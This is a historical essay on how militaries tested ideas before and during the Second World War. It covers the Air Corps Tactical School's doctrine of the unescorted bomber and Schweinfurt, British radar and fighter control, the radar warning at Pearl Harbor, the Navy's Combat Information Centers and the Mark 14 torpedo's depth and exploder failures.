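Mitchell and the Italian general Giulio Douhet had written about bombing whole cities. Greer (1955), in *The Development of Air Doctrine in the Army Air Arm, 1917-1941*, credits a few Tactical School instructors with a more selective idea. One of them, Donald Wilson, had railroad experience and had noticed that an entire line could stop for lack of one ingredient in a lubricant. He thought bombing a few well-chosen factories might stop a national economy in the same way. Finney recounts that the instructors later found an ideal example, a specialized spring that only one firm made. Without that spring, manufacturers could not produce a common type of propeller, and much of American aircraft production was useless.

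Bombers had to attack such small targets in daylight, because crews could not see them well enough at night. Flying by day exposed the bombers to fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but the instructors thought the bombers would survive. They reasoned that fighters would struggle to catch a fast bomber, and would have little time to shoot at it if they caught it. A bomber flying high would be harder to find and hit from the ground. Several bombers in close formation could protect one another with their machine guns.

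The school relied on the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer attached to a telescope, for accuracy from a great height. The bombardier kept the target in view while the device calculated when to release the bombs, allowing for the aircraft's speed, height and sideways drift. Air Corps observers saw it demonstrated in October 1931, and the Army ordered it in 1933. Norden had developed it for the Navy, which later abandoned it for dive bombing, according to Air Force Magazine (2008).

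New aircraft made the argument more convincing. Until about 1930, fighters could easily outfly bombers, but the B-9 and B-10 almost closed the gap. The four-engined B-17, which first flew in 1935, outperformed every fighter the instructors knew of. They took this as a lasting change in air warfare, although fighters were improving too. The Air Corps' P-26 fighter of 1933 had a top speed of 235 miles an hour, and by the end of 1936 the service had obtained two fighters that could reach about 300.

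The argument was weakest on escort. Most instructors agreed that fighters ought to accompany bombers, but they believed that a fighter with enough fuel for the journey would be too heavy to fight well. They decided that the bombers would have to go alone and then persuaded themselves that this would work, which Finney describes as making a virtue of necessity. It was also bad logic, because if nobody could build an escort fighter, the bombers might be unable to make the trip. The fuel problem would hardly affect the enemy's fighters, which would take off close to the factories they were defending.

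Colonel John Curry, the school's commandant, wrote in 1933 that it was very hard to say how much opposition a bomber formation could withstand. He wanted the Air Corps to decide first whether bombers needed escort, and he expected that engineers could build a suitable fighter once they knew what it was for. He also complained that tactics rested on personal opinion and changed from one commander to the next, and he asked for a centre where the service could test tactics. The Air Corps' successor, the Army Air Forces, opened a school of this general kind in October 1942, two months after American heavy bombers began raiding from England.

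### Practice ranges and mock battles

On peacetime ranges, crews dropped practice bombs at a marked target, and scorers measured how far from its centre each bomb landed. Some bombardiers boasted of hitting a 100-foot circle from four miles up, and people said that the Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of civilians and officers set up by the War Department to study the bombing's results, accepted that a limited number of crews had become very precise on the range. These scores measured what a good crew could do with the bombsight in clear weather when nobody was shooting at them.

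Planners were more cautious by 1942. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of an American plan for the air war, assumed an average error of 1,000 feet for bombs dropped from 20,000 feet, with about half landing within that distance. For one German power station, it calculated that 1,728 bombs would score 264 hits, only 19 of them on the turbine building. It then added 15 per cent to the requirement to allow for aircraft that were shot down or failed to find the target.

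Exercises seemed to show that fighters could not catch bombers. After one at Wright Field in Ohio in the early 1930s, an umpire said that aircraft were now so fast and the sky so large that interception was impossible, so developing fighters made little sense. In 1933 Lieutenant Colonel Henry Arnold, who later commanded the Army Air Forces, tested P-26 fighters against B-12 bombers on the Pacific coast. He concluded that existing fighters were inadequate by day and useless against modern bombers at night, but he wanted further tests before the Air Corps accepted this. Colonel Oscar Westover, who commanded the Army's provisional combat air force, reported that existing fighters were useless and that a formation of bombers had enough guns to carry out its mission unaided.

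None of this tested whether a bomber formation could survive an attack. In an exercise, the bombers' gunners did not have to hit anything. Haywood Hansell, a Tactical School instructor who became a general, later admitted that his colleagues' faith in the unescorted bomber had been based more on hope than on fact. He said that in the mid-1930s the Air Corps had "no power turrets, no .50-cal. defensive guns, no accurate gunners".

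The instructors also could not test their ideas about how bombing would affect an economy. The school could not afford to hire economists, and data on foreign countries was hard to get, so the instructors studied American industry and assumed that any other great power's would be similar. They were also guessing that a bombed population would demand peace.

### Chennault's case for fighters

Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the Tactical School for five years, was the most persistent critic. When Arnold's report on the Pacific exercise reached the school, Chennault wrote eight pages attacking it line by line. He objected that the exercise had matched the Air Corps' newest and best bomber with a fighter inferior to the latest foreign models. He also thought the organizers had given the fighter pilots poor warning and made them follow unrealistic procedures. Greer agrees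 that the exercises were rigged for the bombers, while Finney only reports Chennault's claim. Chennault's more useful point was that one fighter's failure to catch one bomber meant little on its own. The Air Corps should have asked what changes in the aircraft, the training or the warning system would have let the fighter succeed.

He thought advance warning mattered most. Fighters could not stay in the air all day in case bombers came, and if they waited until somebody saw bombers near the airfield, they would take off too late. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 50 miles in fifteen minutes. If fighters need fifteen minutes to take off, climb and reach it, somebody has to report it at least 50 miles before the meeting point, and further out if the message takes time to arrive.

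Chennault's answer was a network of observers reporting by telephone, or by radio from ships and isolated posts. They would keep reporting as the bombers flew on, so that the defenders could follow any change of course. A control centre would compare the reports, and the fighter commander would direct his pilots by radio. Chennault knew that Britain and Germany already had warning systems. The United States was too large to cover completely, so he proposed a network that the Army could move to a threatened region. He also warned that no one could defend the Panama Canal or Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, without observation posts at sea.

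In a 1933 exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, fighters with a fuller network of ground observers did intercept the bombers. Chennault concluded that fighters could stop bombers if they had enough warning and distance to act, and that bombers flying deep into enemy territory would need an escort. One exercise could not settle the matter, but the Air Corps now had two conflicting results and a good idea of why they differed, and its leaders still relied on the first.

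Chennault had some influence. He wrote the school's textbook on fighters, the Air Corps eventually endorsed his formation tactics, and he sat on the board that pressed for the faster fighters of 1936, which had a range of about 1,000 miles, compared with 360 for the P-26. But the school never adopted *The Role of Defensive Pursuit*, his 1933 study of the warning network, as an official text. Greer suspects that Chennault hurt his case by being quarrelsome and by often arguing from the battles of the First World War, when the opposing air forces had been close together.

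Accounts differ on what Chennault thought about escort. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that he rejected it as too passive for fighter pilots. Greer, who worked from Air Force records and interviews, says he wanted fighters to be able to escort bombers, and the conclusions from Fort Knox support Greer. Chennault did not oppose bombing either. Colonel Peter Faber, an Air Force officer who studied his career, told the magazine that Chennault's beliefs matched those of a typical bombing advocate of the 1930s.

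Chennault left the school because of ill health and retired as a major in 1937. The magazine adds that his difficult personality had left him with no future in the Air Corps. He was soon using his ideas against the Japanese in China. After he left, fighters had no equally forceful advocate at the school, but some disagreement remained. In 1939 a reviewer whom Finney could not identify commented on a paper by Wilson and disagreed with the school's view that escort was impracticable.

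### The test at Schweinfurt

The British had tried daylight raids on German industry in 1940 and given them up because their losses were too high. American commanders expected the better-armed, higher-flying B-17 to do better. Their Eighth Air Force began operations from England in August 1942 by bombing railway yards in northern France. For nearly a year it had too few aircraft and too short a range to test the theory properly.

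Schweinfurt, in southern Germany, was the kind of target the Tactical School had recommended. Factories in and around the town made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which most machinery needs. On 17 August 1943, by the Survey's figures, 200 B-17s attacked and 36 were lost, or 18 per cent. The raid cut the factories' September production to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Americans returned on 14 October with 228 bombers. German fighters attacked in strength once the bombers had flown beyond the range of their escort. The Americans lost 62 bombers to fighters and anti-aircraft guns, and another 138 came back damaged.

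The October loss rate was 62 out of 228, or 27 per cent. Eighth Air Force crews then had to fly 25 missions to complete a tour. If a crew had the same independent probability *p* of being lost on every mission, its chance of finishing would be (1 − *p*)^25, the formula that applied to the shuttle's run of safe flights. With a *p* of 0.27, that chance is about one in 2,600. At the August rate, it is about one in 140. A crew would have an even chance of finishing only if losses stayed below about 2.7 per cent per mission.

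The crews' real prospects were better than these figures, because they also flew shorter and safer missions. But the Eighth Air Force could not regularly fly raids like Schweinfurt, because three in a row at the October loss rate would have left it with only 39 per cent of the bombers it started with. It suspended deep raids without escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Germans used the time to disperse the factories and redesign equipment to use fewer of these bearings. They also had large stocks, and the bombs had damaged buildings much more than machine tools. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings measurably affected essential war production. The instructors were right that German industry depended on a few factories, but they had underestimated how well it could cope with losing them for a while.

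Bombing was also less accurate than planned. Planners had assumed in 1942 that half of the bombs aimed at precision targets would fall within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, but the Survey found that only about 20 per cent did over the whole war in Europe. The best month was February 1945, when 70 per cent did. A circle with a 1,000-foot radius covers 72 acres, so many of the bombs that fell inside it would still have missed a particular building. Bombers could not hit single buildings regularly until they had laser-guided bombs.

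Cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft fire and hurried training all made bombing less accurate, and so did the close formation meant to protect the bombers. On a practice range each crew could aim for itself, but a formation dropped its bombs in a wide pattern, so only some of them could hit a small target. The Tactical School had counted on tight formations for safety and on the Norden bombsight for accuracy, without allowing enough for how the formations would reduce that accuracy.

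### What could the airmen have known?

The P-51 Mustang, a fighter with enough range to go deep into Germany, became available in December 1943. It had one seat and could outfight most opponents, which the Air Corps had thought impossible for a long-range aircraft. In early 1944, commanders also told escort pilots to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. Pilots often overcount their victories, but by spring the German air force could no longer put up effective opposition. It was running out of experienced pilots, and later of fuel. It did not lack aircraft, since Germany accepted 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, despite heavy bombing of its factories.

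The bombers then had great success against oil. Germany's synthetic fuel plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the main attacks began in May 1944, and 17,000 tons in September. The largest plant, Leuna, repeatedly resumed production within days or weeks after attacks, so the Allies had to bomb it 22 times. The school's idea of bombing a selected vital industry could work, but it took far more bombs than the instructors had imagined and escort fighters they had thought nobody could build.

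Historians disagree about how much to blame the airmen for their mistake. Pfeffer argues that belief in unescorted bombing was logical until the autumn of 1943, given what anyone could have known at the time. The Air Corps was short of money in the 1930s, and many people outside the Tactical School also doubted that a long-range fighter could fight well. An Army manual, *FM 1-15*, allowed for escort wherever the fighters had the range. American planners did ask for an escort aircraft in 1941, but they wanted a large one with a crew of several, and a B-17 with extra guns failed in that role.

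Tami Davis Biddle argues in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* that British and American ideas about bombing rested on largely mistaken assumptions about how easily modern industrial societies would break down, and that cognitive error and bias did much to sustain them. HistoryNet similarly criticizes slogans such as "the bomber will always get through", which it thinks did more to silence debate than to guide anyone.

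Technical limits explain why the Air Corps had no long-range escort in 1935, but not why its leaders were so confident of managing without one. On the question of their confidence, Biddle has the better case. Finney, who is generally sympathetic to the school, concedes "some sketchy thinking" about what would happen when enemy fighters attacked, and thinks a suitable escort might have arrived sooner if the instructors had insisted on one. The Air Corps could have learned a good deal before the war by sending its B-17s against its own newest fighters, with Chennault's observers guiding the fighters.

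Hansell later wrote that if the instructors had known about radar in 1935, they would have seen how easily fighters could find bombers and would never have developed the doctrine. He called their ignorance an asset. Greer disagrees, and thinks they would more probably have kept the bombers and given them an escort.

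## Radar in Britain and the United States, 1935 to 1943

Radar detects distant aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Robert Watson-Watt demonstrated the principle near Daventry in February 1935, when American bombing instructors still thought fighters would rarely find a bomber formation. By 1940 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) could guide fighters towards a raid before it crossed the coast. The United States also had working radar when it entered the war in December 1941, but neither the Army in Hawaii nor the Navy had decided who would interpret what the operators saw, or whom the operators should tell.

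### The defences before radar

The RAF already had an air defence system when radar arrived. After German bombers killed 162 people in London on 13 June 1917, the government put all the capital's defences under Major General E. B. Ashmore. He improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his operations centre so that fighters could respond faster. Alexander's *'Despised and Neglected'* shows that the RAF kept developing this system between the wars and tested it in regular exercises. In 1928 only nine of 57 daytime raids evaded the defences. In 1931 fighters waiting on the ground intercepted 83 per cent of daytime raids on London and 46 per cent of those at night. These figures count interceptions, which are easier than shooting bombers down, but they are far better than the results that convinced American airmen that fighters were useless.

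Britain's air defences were weak because they had too little warning of an attack. The RAF placed its main fighting zone 35 miles inland to give fighters time to take off and climb to the bombers' height, but bombers were getting faster. Engineers tried to detect aircraft further out with giant concrete mirrors that collected engine noise, but these had limited success in the 1933 exercise. Claire Chennault was making a similar case for early warning in the United States that year.

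Historians disagree about who deserves credit for what followed. Barry Posen argued that civilian ministers imposed air defence on an RAF preoccupied with bombing, helped by Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, an outsider who led Fighter Command from 1936. Stephen Rosen thought the RAF's own leaders had supported it since 1923. Alexander's evidence favours Rosen. Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, adds that there was little confusion in the 1930s about how to command the defences, because a command system was already running; radar solved the one problem that this system could not.

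### From radar echo to fighter

The first coastal radar station, at Bawdsey in Suffolk, was working by August 1936. It became part of Chain Home, a line of stations along the south and east coasts with aerials facing the sea. An operator could usually measure an aircraft's distance to within about a kilometre, but could get its direction wrong by as much as 12 degrees. At 60 miles, a 12-degree error would put the plotted position nearly 13 miles from the aircraft.

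Operators telephoned their reports to a filter room, where staff compared them with reports from neighbouring stations. They could draw an arc on a map at the measured distance from each station, and the point where two arcs crossed usually gave a much more accurate position than either station's bearing. The staff also had to decide whether two reports described the same raid, how many aircraft were coming and whether they were hostile. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* credits a group that Watson-Watt set up at Bawdsey in 1937 with developing the filter room, working closely with the RAF. In November 1938 the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory, took over the work.

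Filter room staff passed their conclusions to Fighter Command's operations room, where plotters marked each raid on a map table and the headquarters of the group defending that region was alerted. The group decided which of its sectors should respond. A sector controller then directed the fighters by radio until their pilots could see the enemy. Chain Home could not follow bombers inland, so Observer Corps volunteers tracked them by eye and ear from the coast onwards.

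Controllers also needed to know where their own fighters were. A clockwork device called pip-squeak made a fighter's radio transmit a signal for 14 seconds in every minute. Three ground stations took bearings on the signal, and the point where the bearings crossed gave the fighter's position. Historians usually call the whole arrangement the Dowding system. Its speed depended on its slowest step, and an accurate radar plot was useless if it reached the controller several minutes late.

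### Practising without radar at Biggin Hill

Henry Tizard, a chemist, chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence. In July 1936 he asked the RAF to find out how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if they received its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. The chain of radar stations that would supply such positions did not yet exist, so the controllers had to practise without it.

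The trials began at Biggin Hill, an RAF station in Kent, on 5 August. At first the bombers flew in a straight line from a known point, at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Then the bombers started changing course, and later height and speed. Controllers had to keep working out new courses for the fighters, and sometimes the bombers escaped. Campbell reports in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* that by April 1937 the controllers had brought fighters within three miles of a manoeuvring bomber on 17 of 20 runs, or 85 per cent. A sample this small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 62 and 97 per cent.

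The navigators soon wanted a machine to calculate the fighters' course. Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, the station commander, found a way to judge it by eye instead. A rule credited to Tizard shows why this could work. The controller imagines a line from the fighter to the bomber and notes the angle between that line and the bomber's course. If the fighter flies at the same angle to the line, the two courses form an isosceles triangle. Aircraft of equal speed reach its tip together, while a faster fighter arrives early and can wait.

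The trials tested operational procedures before the equipment was ready. Participants found mistakes while they were still easy to correct, and the squadrons and controllers who would use the procedures helped devise them. An official account that Campbell quotes attributes the practical results partly to the freedom that senior officers gave the people running the trials. The participants also raised questions that would matter later, such as how to tell friendly bombers from hostile ones and what to do if an enemy jammed the radio.

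Dowding was less happy with this freedom. In December 1937 he complained that he had learned of the next set of trials by chance. Campbell portrays him as prickly and too reluctant to prepare for night fighting. She is not a neutral judge, because her father, Sholto Douglas, organized the trials for the Air Ministry and later took over Dowding's command. But the defences were weak at night, since a pilot guided to within three miles of a target could find it on a clear day but not in the dark. Tizard had concluded this from the trials, and Penley's *Early Radar History* says he pressed for radar that fighters could carry. It was not ready when German bombers turned to night raids in 1940, and the RAF Museum's *RADAR* describes the early night fighters as largely ineffectual.

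### Tizard and Lindemann

Tizard's committee first met in January 1935. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and friend of Winston Churchill, joined later that year and wanted more effort on other ideas, including aerial mines that aircraft would drop in the path of bombers. His arguments with Tizard became so bitter that two members, Patrick Blackett and A. V. Hill, resigned in 1936. The Air Ministry then re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

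Douglas, an opponent of Lindemann, later wrote that Lindemann had never really believed in radar. Lindemann's record was better than that suggests. Alexander points out that Lindemann called for a government scientific committee on air defence in August 1934, before Tizard's committee existed, and warned that the Air Ministry could stifle good ideas. It was reasonable to want alternatives while nobody knew whether radar would work. His case weakened as radar improved and the mines remained a distraction.

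Removing Lindemann let the committee get on with its work, but removing dissenters is a poor general rule. It turned out well here because Tizard was right about radar. Unlike most dissenters, Lindemann also had a powerful friend outside the organization, Winston Churchill. After Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann's influence grew and Tizard soon lost most of his. Both outcomes depended at least as much on personal standing as on evidence.

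### The Battle of Barking Creek

Fighter Command had practised with the full system in the summer exercises of 1938 and 1939. Three days into the war, it shot down two of its own aircraft. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs the incident partly from squadron records. At about 6.15 on the foggy morning of 6 September 1939, a searchlight crew on Mersea Island, off Essex, heard an aircraft they could not identify. Dowding later said it was a Dutch civilian plane. Twelve Hurricane fighters took off at 6.30 to investigate.

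The radar station at Canewdon, near Southend, could detect aircraft behind it as well as in front, and an electronic block was supposed to remove the echoes from inland. The block had failed, so British Hurricanes behind the station appeared on the screen as raiders coming in from the sea. Fighter Command sent up more fighters to meet them, and these also looked like raiders, until 116 British aircraft were in the air.

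Spitfires from 74 Squadron found two Hurricanes flying apart from the rest of 56 Squadron and took them for German fighters. They killed one pilot, Montagu Hulton-Harrop, and forced the other to crash-land. The filter room could correct a poor bearing, but these echoes came from real aircraft on the wrong side of the station, and nobody could quickly identify them.

The RAF court-martialled the two pilots who had fired. The evidence focused on whether they should have recognized a Hurricane. Their flight commander, Adolph Malan, admitted ordering the attack but said he had cancelled it by radio, while the pilots insisted they had heard no such order. Black suggests that pip-squeak may have cut Malan off, because it interrupted speech while it transmitted. This is possible, but the device transmitted for 14 seconds in every 60, so even if Malan's aircraft carried one, a brief order had only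 about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a transmission. The court acquitted both pilots.

Technicians should have repaired the fault at Canewdon earlier in 1939, but they didn't discover it was still there until a week after the shooting. Over the following months, the RAF improved recognition training for pilots and ground staff, gave the system's operators more practice, and made technical improvements to the network. Black writes that operators had become better at distinguishing friend from foe by the summer of 1940. Engineers had also developed Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a set carried in an aircraft that replies to radar pulses and so changes how the aircraft's echo looks. IFF was badly behind schedule in 1939 and still not fully in use when the Battle of Britain began. Misidentification remained a danger long afterwards, including in automated air defence systems.

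Practice did not remove every known weakness either. After the 1939 exercises, officers at Bentley Priory discussed how hard it was to hand a raid over from one group to another. A year later they had still not properly solved the problem, and it contributed to a bitter dispute over tactics between two of Dowding's group commanders.

### Opana, 7 December 1941

The US Army had many of the same parts in Hawaii, including mobile radar sets around Oahu and an information centre at Fort Shafter, where plotters marked the reports on a map. *Radar Contact*, DeGering's history of early American radar, includes a picture of an information centre the Army already had in Philadelphia in 1940. But the centre in Hawaii had no full permanent staff, and no liaison officers on duty who could say which friendly aircraft were expected. The radars normally ran from 4 to 7 in the morning, largely for training.

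On 7 December two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept the radar set at Opana running past seven o'clock because their truck to breakfast was late. At 7.02 they detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, but most of the early shift had already left. The officer who took the report, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot with almost no experience of the work. He knew that American B-17s were due from California that morning, assumed that Opana had found them and told Lockard not to worry. The operators tracked the aircraft until about 7.40, when echoes from the surrounding hills hid them. The attack on Pearl Harbor began at about 7.55.

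Tyler's assumption was wrong but understandable, because the B-17s were approaching from a similar direction. He had no reliable way to check it. A Navy inquiry later found that the Army had given him little or no training, no supervision and no staff, and recommended no action against him. In January 1942 the Roberts Commission, appointed by President Roosevelt, accused the senior Army and Navy commanders in Hawaii of dereliction of duty. A congressional committee reached a milder verdict in 1946, finding errors of judgement. It thought the radar warning had no effect chiefly because the Army's commander, Walter Short, had not ordered a proper alert after Washington warned him that war was near.

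The Opana radar station had given more than 50 minutes of warning. A trained staff with a list of friendly flights might have recognized the warning, but ground crews would still have needed to have fighters fuelled and armed. The British had spent years linking and practising these steps, while the Americans in Hawaii first combined them during an attack.

### From Savo Island to the Combat Information Center

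The US Navy had a similar problem inside its ships. On the night of 8 August 1942, soon after US Marines landed on Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands, Japanese warships surprised the Allied force protecting them near Savo Island. According to Quantock's *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942* (2002), the Japanese destroyed four heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 Americans and Australians in about 37 minutes.

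The Allied ships had some warning. The U.S. Navy's *Variation on a Theme* recounts that an unidentified aircraft flew past the cruiser Quincy at about 1 a.m. and that another passed within minutes. The officers on the bridge knew about the aircraft, but nobody told the gunnery stations, and warnings to other ships stopped. Just before 2 a.m., the destroyer Patterson announced that enemy ships were inside the sound. The operation also crossed the boundary between two Allied commands, and according to War on the Rocks, intelligence about Japanese movements could take hours to reach the officers who needed it.

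In *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (2017), the historian Trent Hone studied Savo Island and the four major night battles that followed. He concluded that radar and other sources could have given commanders a clear picture, but that nobody was combining the reports. Each captain had to make sense of them while fighting the ship. In a fast battle, captains became overwhelmed and relied on what they could see themselves.

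In November 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered every ship to set up a Combat Information Center (CIC) to collect and assess such reports. He specified what the centre had to do but let the crews decide how to do it. Ships tried different arrangements and shared the results. One of the best came from the destroyer Fletcher, where the second-in-command, Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room during a battle, watched the displays and told the captain and weapons officers what was happening. Nimitz brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help turn the improvisation into a standard method. By late 1943 Wylie was running a school for captains and crews in the combat zone.

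U.S. Navy's *CIC [Combat Information Center] Yesterday and Today* (1945) describes a cruiser's centre staffed by 27 people. Lookouts and radar operators reported to sailors wearing headphones, and plotters marked the positions of ships and aircraft. Radar operators changed places every 20 or 30 minutes to rest their eyes. An officer called the evaluator compared the reports and advised the captain. The evaluator had to understand tactics, so the ship's second-in-command usually did the job, although few of these officers had had time for full training. Many of the other officers were new to the Navy, and the carrier Wasp's centre at one time included a college professor, a lawyer and a meat salesman.

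The new centres seemed to work. After sinking three Japanese destroyers in November 1943, Captain Arleigh Burke reported no confusion at any time. But he had also trained his captains in better torpedo tactics, and in June 1943 the fleet had issued a common manual, PAC-10, which let ships fight together at short notice without long instructions from a new commander. These changes came too close together for anyone to measure the effect of the centres alone.

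Hone sees the episode as a success for decentralized learning, in which many ships experiment at once and the fleet adopts the best results. He also argues that without the defeats of 1942, flaws in the Navy's earlier methods would have stayed hidden. That seems to overstate how much combat was needed to reveal them. Controllers at Biggin Hill had used a few borrowed aircraft in peacetime to discover how hard it was to process information about a moving enemy. The US Navy had less time to practise, since radar reached most of its ships only shortly before the war or during it, but it could have tested how a captain coped with several streams of reports at night.

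Timothy Wolters's 2003 dissertation, *Managing a sea of information*, traces the CIC back to the Navy's first experiments with wireless telegraphy in 1899. He argues that captains, who could once command with little help, gradually came to share the thinking with many people. Faulkner (2014), reviewing Wolters's later book *Information at Sea*, notes that early British experience, submarine hunting in the Atlantic and air attacks in the Pacific also shaped the CIC. This history is largely compatible with Hone's account, but it makes Guadalcanal one cause among several. The battles there made the problem urgent, and the officers who solved it drew on decades of work with radio.

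### Scientists at headquarters

Nimitz's staff studied combat reports alongside its many other duties, while British commands had begun to employ scientists for whom this was the main job. Operational research, the scientific study of how a force uses its equipment in practice, grew directly out of radar. At Biggin Hill, B. G. Dickens worked on converting filtered radar plots into courses for fighters. In 1937 another scientist, E. J. C. Dixon, developed procedures with Warrant Officer R. M. Woodley, who had been responsible for a fighter operations room since at least 1931. The RAF's official history, *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, dates the formation of a research section at Stanmore, close to Fighter Command's headquarters, to August and September 1939. Copp's *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (2017) credits Tizard's determination to apply scientific methods to the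 whole range of military activity.

The section was a standing group, so it could follow a problem from month to month. Its members could read operational records and watch crews at work, and they reported to the command that used the equipment. They could therefore tell a commander unwelcome things without first persuading the people who had designed the radar. In May 1940 they helped Dowding show, with a graph, that he was losing fighters in France faster than factories could replace them. He showed the War Cabinet the graph when he argued against sending more. Scientists and commanders could only advise ministers, who sent some more squadrons before they stopped.

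Blackett, who had resigned over Lindemann, took the approach to the Army's anti-aircraft guns in 1940. Early in the night bombing of Britain, the guns fired roughly 20,000 shells for every aircraft they brought down. By the following summer the figure was about 4,000. Blackett's group helped gunners make better use of radar data, though improved equipment and practice account for part of the fall. The group also noticed that guns on the coast appeared to need only half as many shells per aircraft as guns inland. They eventually realized that the coastal gunners' scores were probably too high, because investigators could check inland claims by looking for wreckage but had nothing to inspect when an aircraft was claimed over the sea.

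RAF Bomber Command had no operational research section until September 1941. The month before, a civil servant named D. M. Butt had examined photographs from night raids and found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Lindemann, whom Tizard's colleagues had found so obstructive over radar, had commissioned the study. Fighter controllers could usually learn within minutes that they had sent pilots to the wrong place, but bomber crews could return from a night raid believing that they had hit the target, and without photographs their commanders had little reason to doubt them.

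## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1926 to 1943

American submarine captains in the Pacific, unlike Britain's night bomber crews, could often see through the periscope that an attack had failed. From December 1941 they reported torpedoes that ran under ships, exploded early or hit without exploding. For months the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed, built and tested the torpedo, mainly blamed the captains' shooting. Some captains probably were shooting badly, but the torpedo had all three faults, and the Navy took 21 months to correct them.

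### How the torpedo should have worked

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of the Navy's newer submarines. It was about 20 feet long, carried some 500 pounds of explosive and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. A diaphragm controlled its depth, with sea water pressing on one side and a spring on the other. The crew set the spring to match the water pressure at the depth they wanted. If the pressure was too low, the mechanism turned the rudders to take the torpedo down.

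Battleships had armour and outer compartments along their sides to absorb a torpedo's blast, but little protection underneath, so the bureau wanted to explode the charge a few feet below the keel. Its Mark 6 exploder detected the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed beneath a ship, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil, which vacuum tubes amplified to release a firing pin. A contact exploder served as a back-up. If the torpedo struck the hull, the jolt dislodged a metal ring, which released the same pin.

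Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, doubts that the Navy still needed the magnetic exploder when war came. In the 1920s, the Navy expected submarines to fight beside its battleships and attack the enemy's. Surface fleets then became too fast for submarines to keep up, so unarmoured merchant ships were the more likely targets, but nobody revised the requirement for the exploder.

### Two live shots

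The bureau began work on the exploder in 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. In May 1926 a torpedo carrying it sank an old submarine. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history, this was the first shot. But The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* describes photographs of two shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 99 per cent. The bureau never again tried to destroy a target with this exploder before the war.

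Money was one reason. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and from 1923 to 1934 the whole Navy's budget averaged less than $350 million a year. The Navy was also reluctant to supply ships as targets. It once offered the bureau an old destroyer due for scrapping, but it forbade a live warhead and wanted the bureau to pay for refloating the ship if it sank, and the bureau declined.

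In fleet exercises, crews set practice shots to run under the target to avoid damaging torpedoes and ships, and nobody measured how far under they ran. Practice torpedoes carried a head full of liquid, which they expelled at the end of the run so that they would float. When the bureau packed more explosive into the real warhead, it did not make the practice head heavier to match.

Secrecy made matters worse. The bureau feared that other navies would redesign their hulls if they learned of the magnetic exploder, so it gave the fleet a version without the magnetic parts until 1941. Even then, according to HistoryNet, only captains and torpedo officers could see the manual, although enlisted sailors had to maintain the device. Britain, Germany and Italy already had their own magnetic exploders.

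Newport had held a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes since 1923, which suited New England politicians who wanted to keep the jobs. A history published by the Naval Submarine League blames this isolation for Newport's failure to keep up with engineering elsewhere. Yet the bureau brought in three private companies to help develop its gunnery computers, which were just as secret.

The torpedo showed problems before the war. In a 1938 exercise off California, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads from the bottom, 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance. In 1939 Newport reported that the magnetic exploder was going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly.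 The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

### Running too deep

*Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that on 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired twelve torpedoes at four ships and hit none. Its captain, Tyrell Jacobs, had the magnetic exploders switched off on the same patrol and got into trouble for it.

The bureau sent an expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker, to investigate in January 1942. An officer who went through the inspection later recalled having to correct Walker's work after he turned a torpedo's gyroscope the wrong way round, which would have made the torpedo run erratically. By the officer's account, Walker pointed out no mistakes by the crew, but his report blamed the crews for all the trouble. This account gives only one side, but the bureau did continue to blame the crews.

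By then Newport had its own evidence. Tests in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. New tests early in 1942 gave the same figure, and the bureau sent out a general warning in April. It argued that four feet hardly mattered against a large warship, and that if a torpedo passed under a smaller ship, the magnetic exploder, which was untested, would detonate the torpedo anyway.

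Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in western Australia, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran himself. In June 1942 his staff bought 500 feet of net from a fisherman and hung it in deep water near Albany. They filled a practice head with a solution that made it as heavy as a warhead. The first torpedo, set for 10 feet, cut the net at 25 feet. The next day, two more ran 8 and 11 feet too deep, for an average error of about 11 feet. By then, American submarines had already fired more than 800 torpedoes in the war.

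The bureau objected that Lockwood's practice head was shorter than a warhead and had upset the torpedo's balance. Lockwood answered this reasonable objection by lengthening the head and repeating the test, and he got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then pressured the bureau, which fired torpedoes through nets from a submarine instead of a barge. On 1 August the bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep.

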